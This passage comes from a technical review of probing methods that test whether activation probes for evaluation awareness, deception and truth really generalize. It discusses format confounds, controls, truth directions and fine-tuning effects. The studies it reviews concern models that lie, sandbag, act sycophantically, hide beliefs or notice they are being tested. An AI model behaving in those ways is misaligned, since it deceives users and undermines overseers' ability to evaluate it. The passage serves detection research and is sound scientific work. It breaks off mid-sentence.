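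Instead of crossing formats, researchers can match them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains six of its ten probes on sentences in which a model remarks in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The negative examples are sentences of the same length and format from reasoning without such remarks, and no prompt contributes to both training and test data. This removes the benchmark template as a cue. However, the positive sentences will often contain words like "test", so the probes could respond to the vocabulary.

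### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Many evaluation-awareness probes are built from a pair of instructions rather than from benchmark data. One instruction announces a test, the other describes ordinary use, and the probe is the difference between the average activations under the two. The wording of the instructions is itself a kind of format. In a single-author preprint, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the probe depends on that wording.

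Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37. That is well above the cosine of random directions in a large layer, so the wordings have something in common, but most of each direction is specific to its wording.

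The value of 0.9995 is partly due to the design. Only the instructions differ within a pair, so a single task is enough to recover nearly the whole direction (cosine 0.99). Noël found a cosine of 0.93 between directions built from separate halves of another group's contrast set, where the items themselves vary. For most published probes, 0.93 is a fairer standard, and 0.37 is still far below it.

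The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of tests. Noël applied each direction to 400 prompts that were not used to construct it, and scored each model by the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the layer where this distance was greatest. The table gives the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, in billions of parameters. Every row uses the same description of the test, which places the model in a trial that human supervisors are watching.

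| Description of ordinary use | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation over four models is a weak basis for any claim about size, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the high score of the smallest model. Noël argues, however, that one wording cannot support such a claim. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The slopes on one half of the test prompts predicted those on the other half well (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples), so the trends were not just noise from the choice of prompts. The sign of the correlation also varied with the wording in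 six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2.

Two earlier studies had disagreed about this sign. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size, and Manek (2026) found that it falls. Both published correlations lie within the range that Noël obtained by changing the wording, so wording could explain the disagreement, though the two studies also used different models. Averaging over more test prompts would not help much, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison of models needs about nine wordings even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

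### A control that uses only the surface

Noël then tested whether the 400 scored prompts could be classified without a language model. In this widely used test set, the "testing" examples are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier given only each prompt's words, without their order, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. With shuffled labels, it reached 0.515. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, so matching lengths would have left most of the problem. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for tests and "write" and "message" for ordinary requests.

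This control tests the test set and does not show what any particular probe reads. The word classifier learned from labels in the test set and the probes never saw those labels, so comparing its higher score with theirs is unfair. But the control shows that a probe could get a perfect score here without detecting anything about evaluation. Noël found the same figure of 0.993 for a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions for studying refusal, so the problem is not limited to evaluation awareness.

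### Control tasks and selectivity

Interpretability researchers already had a well-known control for misleading probe accuracy, but it addresses a different cause. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word.

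They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on real labels, but the larger one can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

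That explanation points to a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe trained on random labels may still rely on information in the representation. If a layer clearly encodes the identity of each word, even a simple probe can learn which random label goes with which word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation.

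Selectivity doesn't reveal whether a probe reads only the format of a prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are tests in benchmark format, the other half are casual requests, and a probe reads only the format. When trained on the real labels, the probe classifies new prompts perfectly. If each prompt instead gets a random label, format predicts nothing and the probe scores 50% on new prompts. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 50 points, the highest value one could expect with two equally common classes. High selectivity therefore can't distinguish the target property from another property that predicts the same labels, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) overstates the case when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

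Researchers can adapt the control task to a confound they have identified. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves everything that position can predict. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

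The equivalent for prompts is to shuffle the labels within each format. In the standard training data for evaluation awareness, every benchmark prompt has the label "evaluation", so shuffling changes nothing. The control probe is therefore identical to the real one, and selectivity is zero. No probe can separate context from format using such data.

### Random directions

A control task is also poorly suited to directions like those in Noël's study, which researchers build from one set of prompts and apply unchanged to another. Researchers do not fit these directions to the test labels, so memorisation cannot inflate the scores, but an easy test set can. If benchmark questions and casual requests lie far apart in representation space, many directions will partly separate them, including directions unrelated to evaluation. A better check is to measure how well a direction without the relevant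 content scores.

One control is to draw random vectors. Another is to choose at random which prompt in each contrasting pair counts as the test. Noël prefers the second control because it preserves the prompts and the way the direction is calculated. In four models, each with two ways of presenting the prompts, the average score of these content-free directions was between 70% and 116% of the published score. The published score clearly exceeded the control with only one presentation in three of the models, and with neither in the fourth.

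Scores without content can be this high because researchers often report only the best layer. Suppose the AUROC of a random direction varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently in each of ten layers. If researchers choose the layer farthest from 0.5 and ignore the sign, half of all random directions will reach the equivalent of 0.68 or more. Researchers therefore have to choose the control's best layer in the same way as the probe's. Noël estimated how much this choice raised the scores of Chaudhary and colleagues and subtracted that amount. The scores' correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so choosing the best layer appears to explain little of that correlation.

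Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used random vectors as a control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, this direction separated MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer. They take this as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

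The average AUROC of random directions is bound to be close to 0.5, however far apart the two classes are, because a random direction is just as likely as its reverse, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The relevant measure is how widely the scores of individual directions vary. Heidari and colleagues report a narrow spread, which is better evidence than the average, but the closest comparison for a best-layer score would be the score of each random direction at its own best layer.

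A probe that beats every random direction may still be reading format. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK prompts and user requests differ in topic, style and length. They argue that this is unlikely to matter because their 16 pairs differ only in words that indicate a test or ordinary use. This prevents the direction from picking up a template in those pairs, but words such as "AI evaluator" may activate some of the same features as the layout of an exam question. The direction would then respond to that layout in the test set.

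One result in the paper suggests that the direction depends on the benchmark. With activations averaged over the whole prompt, the AUROC for the 49-billion-parameter model fell to about 0.3 in the middle layers. A threshold set on two other benchmarks was reversed on MASK, so tests did not consistently fall on one side of ordinary requests along the direction.

A stricter control would use a direction made from format alone. Devbunova's casual requests and their benchmark-style rewrites would suit this, because both are examples of ordinary use. If the direction between them separated a test set as well as the evaluation direction did, format would be enough to explain the score.

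### Deception probes in new styles

Probes for deception raise the same problem, because researchers usually produce lies by instructing the model to lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked four sizes of Gemma 3, a 2025 model family, to answer 1,000 factual questions honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. A linear probe on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

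Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's. The probe's average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and to 0.485 for the largest (27 billion). Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the stylistic differences the probe had relied on.

To see whether more varied training would help, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data. That is too simple for the largest model, because this experiment also used a different layer:

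| Probe on the largest model | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained on plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Almost nine tenths of the improvement came before the probe was trained on any new style. Plain answers could not have guided the choice of layer, because the probe scores close to 1 on them at both layers. Varied data may therefore be more useful for finding a layer where the probe is stable than for retraining the probe.

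Robustness to style does not show what the probe detects. In 29–41% of the examples with instructions to lie, the model may not have lied, often because it gave the correct answer anyway. The probe separated these answers from honest ones about as well as it separated successful lies from honest ones (0.998 against 1.000 in the largest model). It evidently responds to the instruction, or to an intention that follows from it, rather than to whether the answer is false. Adding styles cannot show which of the two it responds to, since every deceptive example still contains an instruction to deceive.

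Kumar's surface control does not settle this either. A classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.48 for the largest model, so the words did not reveal the label. But the classifier's input cannot have included the instruction, because that would have made the task trivial. A surface control should have access to everything the network processes before it answers, including the instruction.

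### Perfect transfer across languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a transfer that looks much more impressive. A probe trained on English lies about capital cities in Qwen2.5-1.5B detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe used the cosines between each input's activations and those for 48 fixed English prompts, rather than the activations themselves. This method also allows comparisons between models with layers of different sizes.

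The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with meaningless filler, raising their average length from 42.8 tokens to 72.9, the same as the prompts for lies. Transfer remained perfect in all four languages, so length is an unlikely explanation. But the prompts also differed in format. The lies all came from a template that invites the model to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were direct questions. Padding adds filler to the honest prompts without removing this difference, so the two formats remain as easy to distinguish as before.

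The probe probably still uses some representation that the model shares between languages, because words in Russian and Chinese look nothing like their English counterparts. But that representation could mean "we are playing a fiction game" as easily as "this answer is a lie". Nyoma raises the same concern about the template in an experiment where probes transferred perfectly between geography, science and history.

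Nyoma varied the template in a comparison of three models. A second set of lies came from a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model and 0.821 between models. Nyoma takes this as evidence that the template does not explain the signal. The scores are well above chance, but in both templates the false answer is part of a game, so they still share a cue that a plain question lacks.

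When Nyoma used the padding in tests of transfer between models, the AUROC from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that the probe ranked the two classes in almost completely reversed order. Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the padding, so the supposedly neutral text had become a strong signal in the honest class.

A better control would use the fiction game in both classes and change only whether the character must answer truthfully or lie. The prompts would then be nearly the same length without filler. A probe that detects only the game would score 0.5 in every language, but one that detects the instruction to lie could still succeed. To separate that instruction from the lie itself, the test would also need cases in which the model disobeys.

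## What a failed transfer shows

A probe can fail in the target domain even if the network has learned a representation of the concept that works in both domains, so the failure alone does not prove that the network hasn't learned one. Suppose a shape probe fitted to red pictures fails on blue ones. The network may encode shape in the same way in both colours, while the probe relies on another feature that accompanies squares only when they are red. The probe may have found the right direction but kept a threshold that suits only red pictures. The researchers may have read a layer in which shape and colour were still entangled. Or, if they fine-tuned the network on red pictures, they may have damaged a feature that used to work for blue ones.

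A useful first check is to train another probe on labelled blue pictures. If this probe also fails, shape is not linearly readable from blue pictures at that layer, so no linear probe could have transferred. If it succeeds, shape is linearly readable from blue pictures, but the red-trained probe did not detect it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a clear case of such a miss in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. This probe's AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, although it could use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

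Yoo and Skapars then searched these 100 directions for a small subset that would transfer, and refitted the probe on the role-play data using only that subset. With about 14 directions, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. The role-play data was therefore enough to fit a probe that transfers, but ordinary training gave more weight to other directions. Because the search used labelled sandbagging examples, 0.832 is an upper bound, not a zero-shot result. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any target data, the AUROC rose only to 0.662.

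### The dispute over a truth direction

The longest argument about failed transfer concerns truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained such a probe on affirmative statements, and it accurately classified new ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reported that this probe and an unsupervised alternative failed to generalize in very basic ways (their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives the model as LLaMA 30B). The first probe failed on statements containing the word "not". They concluded that it had learned something that correlated with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

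In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence for a more general direction in Llama 2 models. A probe trained on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding "smaller than" statements was over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The training and test statements share almost no vocabulary.

They also checked whether their probes had learned which statements were probable instead of which were true. For affirmative statements about cities, the probability that the largest model assigned to a statement correlated at 0.85 with its truth. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended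 to be false, so probability alone cannot explain the success of the truth probes.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that probes fail on negation because the model represents both truth and another feature, which might be how closely the words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. This association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could therefore learn either feature.

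Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned a similar idea into a model of the activations. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation vector is then approximately

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the dataset, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. This is the structure of the coloured figures in $(s, c, sc)$, with truth in place of shape and negation in place of colour. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and equally long, these two sums are also perpendicular, and a probe trained on affirmative statements is at chance on negated ones. Yet $t_G$ separates both.

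Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama 3 8B from true and false statements with and without "not". Along $t_G$, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98. Along $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Affirmative and negated statements also needed slightly different thresholds, so they built a classifier that estimates whether a statement is negated and adjusts for it. Marks and Tegmark had avoided this problem by centring their data, which suits a study of directions but hides any failure caused by the threshold.

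When Bürger and colleagues left one topic out of training and tested on it, their classifier reached 93.9% accuracy and ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6%. On lies and honest replies that the model produced in role-play scenarios, such as a house sale with a hidden termite problem, their classifier reached 93.8%, but logistic regression fell to 79%. Both classifiers learned from the same simple statements, so the weaker result for logistic regression reflects how it was fitted more than what the model represents. The role-play test used only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

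Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. The probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Part of the disagreement arises because the two papers studied different variables. Marks and Tegmark studied whether a statement in the model's input is true, and explicitly excluded whether the model's own answer is right.

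The experiments of Orgad and colleagues also show how easily researchers can underestimate what a model encodes by probing the wrong token. In Mistral-7B-Instruct's responses to mathematical questions, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.74, while a probe on the last token of the answer within the response reached 0.92.

### Negation from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues probed one layer, the twelfth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes fitted the same way in the middle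 layers worked well on negated statements.

They then measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along $t_G$ and $t_P$. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.10 and 0.38. If the two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

$$\alpha = \frac{0.10 - 0.38}{0.10 + 0.38} \approx -0.58$$

which is negative enough to produce an AUROC near 0 when the classes are well separated. At layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, which gives $\alpha \approx 0$, and in the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the two directions were opposed in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. A probe that fails on negation in one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

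This complicates the claim in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that such failures come from the models rather than the probes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Transfer failed for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. More capable models may well represent truth more consistently. But the study probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures might disappear with probes trained a few layers later.

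Other failures persisted in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version had only 0.57. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can handle two cities by comparing facts directly, without counting. The model evidently encodes something about the answer in both cases, but a linear probe does not transfer from one to the other. The five-city statements are also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of length.

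Transfer can also depend on whether the prompt includes a question. When the model was asked whether a statement was correct before being shown it, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. Transfer was weak without the question, perhaps because a model that only reads a statement may not compute its truth in a form the probe can detect.

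### Truth, lies and sycophancy

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides of the dispute are right, because general and specific truth directions coexist. The paper tests probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using ten datasets. Five contain plain statements whose truth is definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. Three are existing tests of deception, and two are new.

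One of the new datasets contains sycophantic lies. The researchers first asked the model a science question, then repeated it with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The honest examples have the same biography and question, but the user prefers the answer the model already gave.

In the other new dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement breaks this instruction, so they label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

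Probes trained on any of the five plain kinds of truth worked well on the other four, and on some of the deception tests. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, they scored only about 0.55. A probe trained on all ten datasets did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

The labels for expectation-inverted lies reverse literal truth, so a probe that detected literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, while one that detected whether the model was following the instruction could reach 1. The score near 0.55 fits neither description. In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on plain statements, well below chance, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

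Role-play makes it hard to say what a truth probe should measure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. A probe cannot separate such answers using differences between prompts, so this comparison removes one format cue that can inflate a score. Bürger, who argued for a general truth direction in 2024, is a co-author.

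Failure could still mean that the model lacked a belief to detect. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed this with 13 models trained to hide a belief. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held the belief, which also affected their behaviour on other tasks. Two kinds of activation probe that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models, but their failure is not evidence that the belief was missing. A language model that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

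### A cosine that takes the data into account

Ying and colleagues show that the angle between probes for different tasks can be misleading. Some researchers argue against a general truth direction because these probes are almost perpendicular. But the activations Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions and vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions. Where the activations hardly vary, a probe's weights have almost no effect on its output, yet they count fully towards the ordinary cosine similarity between probes.

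Suppose the third coordinate of a representation is always zero. The probes $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 0, -3)$ then give every input the same score, although their cosine is −0.8. The *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

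Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of probes trained in two domains, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The measure is 1 for the two probes in the example. Across pairs of datasets, it predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. When the test data come from domain B, the probe trained on B separates the classes almost perfectly, so its scores closely follow the labels. A probe from A whose scores correlate strongly with those scores must also follow the labels, and therefore transfers. The measure shows that a small ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate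 truth directions. But computing it requires a probe fitted to the target domain, and it does not explain why two domains should share a direction.

### Adding up separate directions

The jointly trained probe could have succeeded even if the ten domains shared no feature. Suppose the network represents truth along $u_A$ in domain A and along a perpendicular direction $u_B$ in domain B. A probe with direction $u_A + u_B$ separates true from false in both domains, because its dot products with $u_A$ and $u_B$ are both positive, but it uses unrelated features in the two domains.

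Summing directions increases the error only slightly when the classes are far apart. With $k$ perpendicular directions of equal length, the sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. The table applies the earlier error formula to ten domains, assuming that the scatter is equal in all directions, each domain has its own threshold, and the distance from each class mean to the midpoint is six times the scatter.

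| Truth directions in the ten domains | Trained on one other domain | Trained on all ten | Trained on the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 50% | 97.1% | 50% |
| 5% of their squared length in common | 61.8% | 98.9% | 77.7% |

The jointly trained probe is almost equally accurate in both rows, so its accuracy hardly distinguishes them. Training a probe on nine domains and testing it on the tenth distinguishes them better. If the ten directions have nothing in common, no amount of training on nine domains helps with the tenth. If they share even a small component, that component adds up across the nine domains while the domain-specific parts do not reinforce one another, so the probe transfers better than any probe trained on one domain.

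Ying and colleagues evaluated their joint probe by cross-validation, so they tested it on new statements from the same domains it was trained on. They acknowledge that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones. Liu and colleagues (2024), whom Ying and colleagues cite, provide better evidence for a common component. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks. The leave-one-topic-out test of Bürger and colleagues provides similar evidence, though their topics are far more alike than sycophancy and geography are.

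The same objection applies to one of the two erasure experiments by Ying and colleagues. They trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions. The first probe was between 85% and 100% accurate in every domain, and the later ones also did well. But because each probe was trained on all domains together, its direction could be a sum of domain-specific directions. After removing these five directions and others shared by groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere, which is good evidence that domain-specific directions exist alongside whatever the domains share.

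The other experiment avoids joint training. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one kind of truth, then trained probes on each of the other domains and tested transfer between those domains. The probes remained as accurate as before within their own domains. They still transferred to some domains but failed completely on others.

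The results fit a mixture in which some directions serve several domains and others serve only one. If all the domains relied on one common feature, erasing it in one domain would have stopped transfer among all the others, and if they had nothing in common, there would have been no transfer to begin with. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping directions to these results, directions shared by three to six domains accounted for most of them, rather than a direction shared by all ten. This supports their idea of a spectrum better than it supports a fully general truth direction.

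They also tested whether adding a direction to the activations changes a model's answers. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log probability for the correct answer minus its log probability for a plausible wrong answer. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore changed by about 5% and 7%, which is weak evidence of what a stronger intervention would do. The training data for the general direction also included sycophantic lies, while the questions tested only factual knowledge.

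### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can move directions further apart. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on plain truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the comparison shows only that geometry and sycophancy change together, and in two Qwen models the change in geometry appeared only when the researchers regularised their probes more strongly.

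Research on images shows more clearly how a classifier can fail while its features remain useful. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that had learned to rely on backgrounds, for example by classifying a bird as a waterbird because it was in front of water. They refitted only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the label. This restored much of the accuracy on birds in unusual places. The networks had learned features of the birds themselves, but the original last layer had given too much weight to the background. As with any refitted output layer, this result shows only that the information could be read from the features.

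Fine-tuning sometimes changes the features a network has learned. Ananya Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning a whole network can give better results on the source domain but worse results on the target domain than fitting only a new output layer.

A network with three weights shows how this happens. It computes $v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$, and the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has left $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new output weight starts at $v = 0$. Only $x_1$ is nonzero in the source domain, and only $x_2$ is nonzero in the target. Training $v$ alone gives $v = 1$, which produces correct answers in both domains. If gradient descent with very small steps trains all three weights, it stops at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. Their product is 1, so the source answers are correct,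 but $b_2$ is still 1 because $x_2$ was always zero during training. Every answer in the target is therefore 21% too small.

The distortion occurs because the feature weights adjust while the output weight is still wrong. Kumar and colleagues proposed fitting the output layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first step leaves nothing for fine-tuning to change.

Copying part of a network can also reduce accuracy. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two random halves and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. Accuracy fell when they copied more than two layers, which might mean that the higher layers were too specific to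 their original classes.

The control was to copy the lower layers of a network and train new upper layers on the same classes as before. The copied features came from this task, so they could not be too specific for it. Yet accuracy fell when the network was cut in the middle, most of all after the fourth and fifth layers. The neurons on either side of the cut had adapted to one another during training, and retraining the upper layers could not restore that arrangement. When the cut came after the sixth or seventh layer, this effect had largely gone, and specificity explained most of the loss in transfer.

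These networks date from 2014, but the control applies to any experiment that transplants layers, such as the attention-layer transfers of Jiang and colleagues. Copying the same layers back into a network trained on the original task would show how much is lost by separating them from the other layers.

### Transfer in one direction only

Sometimes a probe trained in domain A works in B, while one trained in B fails in A. In brain imaging, a difference in noise between two sets of recordings can produce the same asymmetry, so Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck warned against concluding from it that B's representation contains A's, or that A is the more general domain.

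The error formula shows why. The cosine between the directions of A and B is the same whichever domain the probe is trained on, but accuracy also depends on the distance between the classes in the target relative to their scatter. Suppose the cosine is 0.5 and the class means are equally far apart in both domains, but A has four times as much scatter. If half the distance between the means equals the scatter in A, it is four times the scatter in B. A probe trained on A then classifies 97.7% of B correctly, while a probe trained on B classifies only 69.1% of A correctly. With few training examples, scatter also has an opposite effect, because more scatter in the source gives a poorer estimate of the direction.

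Noise can even make a probe transfer well in one direction and rank the classes in reverse in the other. Logistic regression and similar methods give less weight to noisy coordinates, so their probes depend on how the source data are scattered. Suppose the class difference is $(4, 4)$ in A and $(4, -4)$ in B, so the two differences are perpendicular. In A, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, and in B these are swapped. The best linear probe for each domain is almost perfect in that domain. The probe for A relies mainly on the first coordinate, where the class differences agree, and has an AUROC of about 0.85 on B. The probe for B relies mainly on the second, where they have opposite signs, and has an AUROC of about 0.15 on A.

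Ying and colleagues attribute the asymmetric transfer between their datasets to directions that only some domains share. That may be right, but differences in noise could explain some of the asymmetry. One way to check is to add noise to the cleaner domain until its scatter matches the other domain's in size and shape, then repeat both transfers.

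## Whether the network uses what transfers

A probe can transfer perfectly even if the network never uses the information the probe reads. Suppose two units encode the shape of a figure, $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = s$, and the network's output depends only on $h_2$. A probe fitted to $h_1$ on red pictures will classify every blue picture correctly, but setting $h_1$ to zero would not change any of the network's answers. To find out whether the network relies on a variable, researchers can give it new tasks and examine how it generalizes, or change its activations and check how its output changes.

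### Random tasks that depend on a hidden state

Many rules can fit a few labelled examples, so the rule a network adopts after training on them reveals its *inductive bias*, the kind of function it tends to learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the *inductive bias probe*. Unlike most probes, which fit a classifier to frozen representations, it fine-tunes the network itself.

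Researchers first choose a hidden state that they think governs the data, such as the arrangement of pieces in a board game. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two scores, one for respecting the state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing between states (D-IB):

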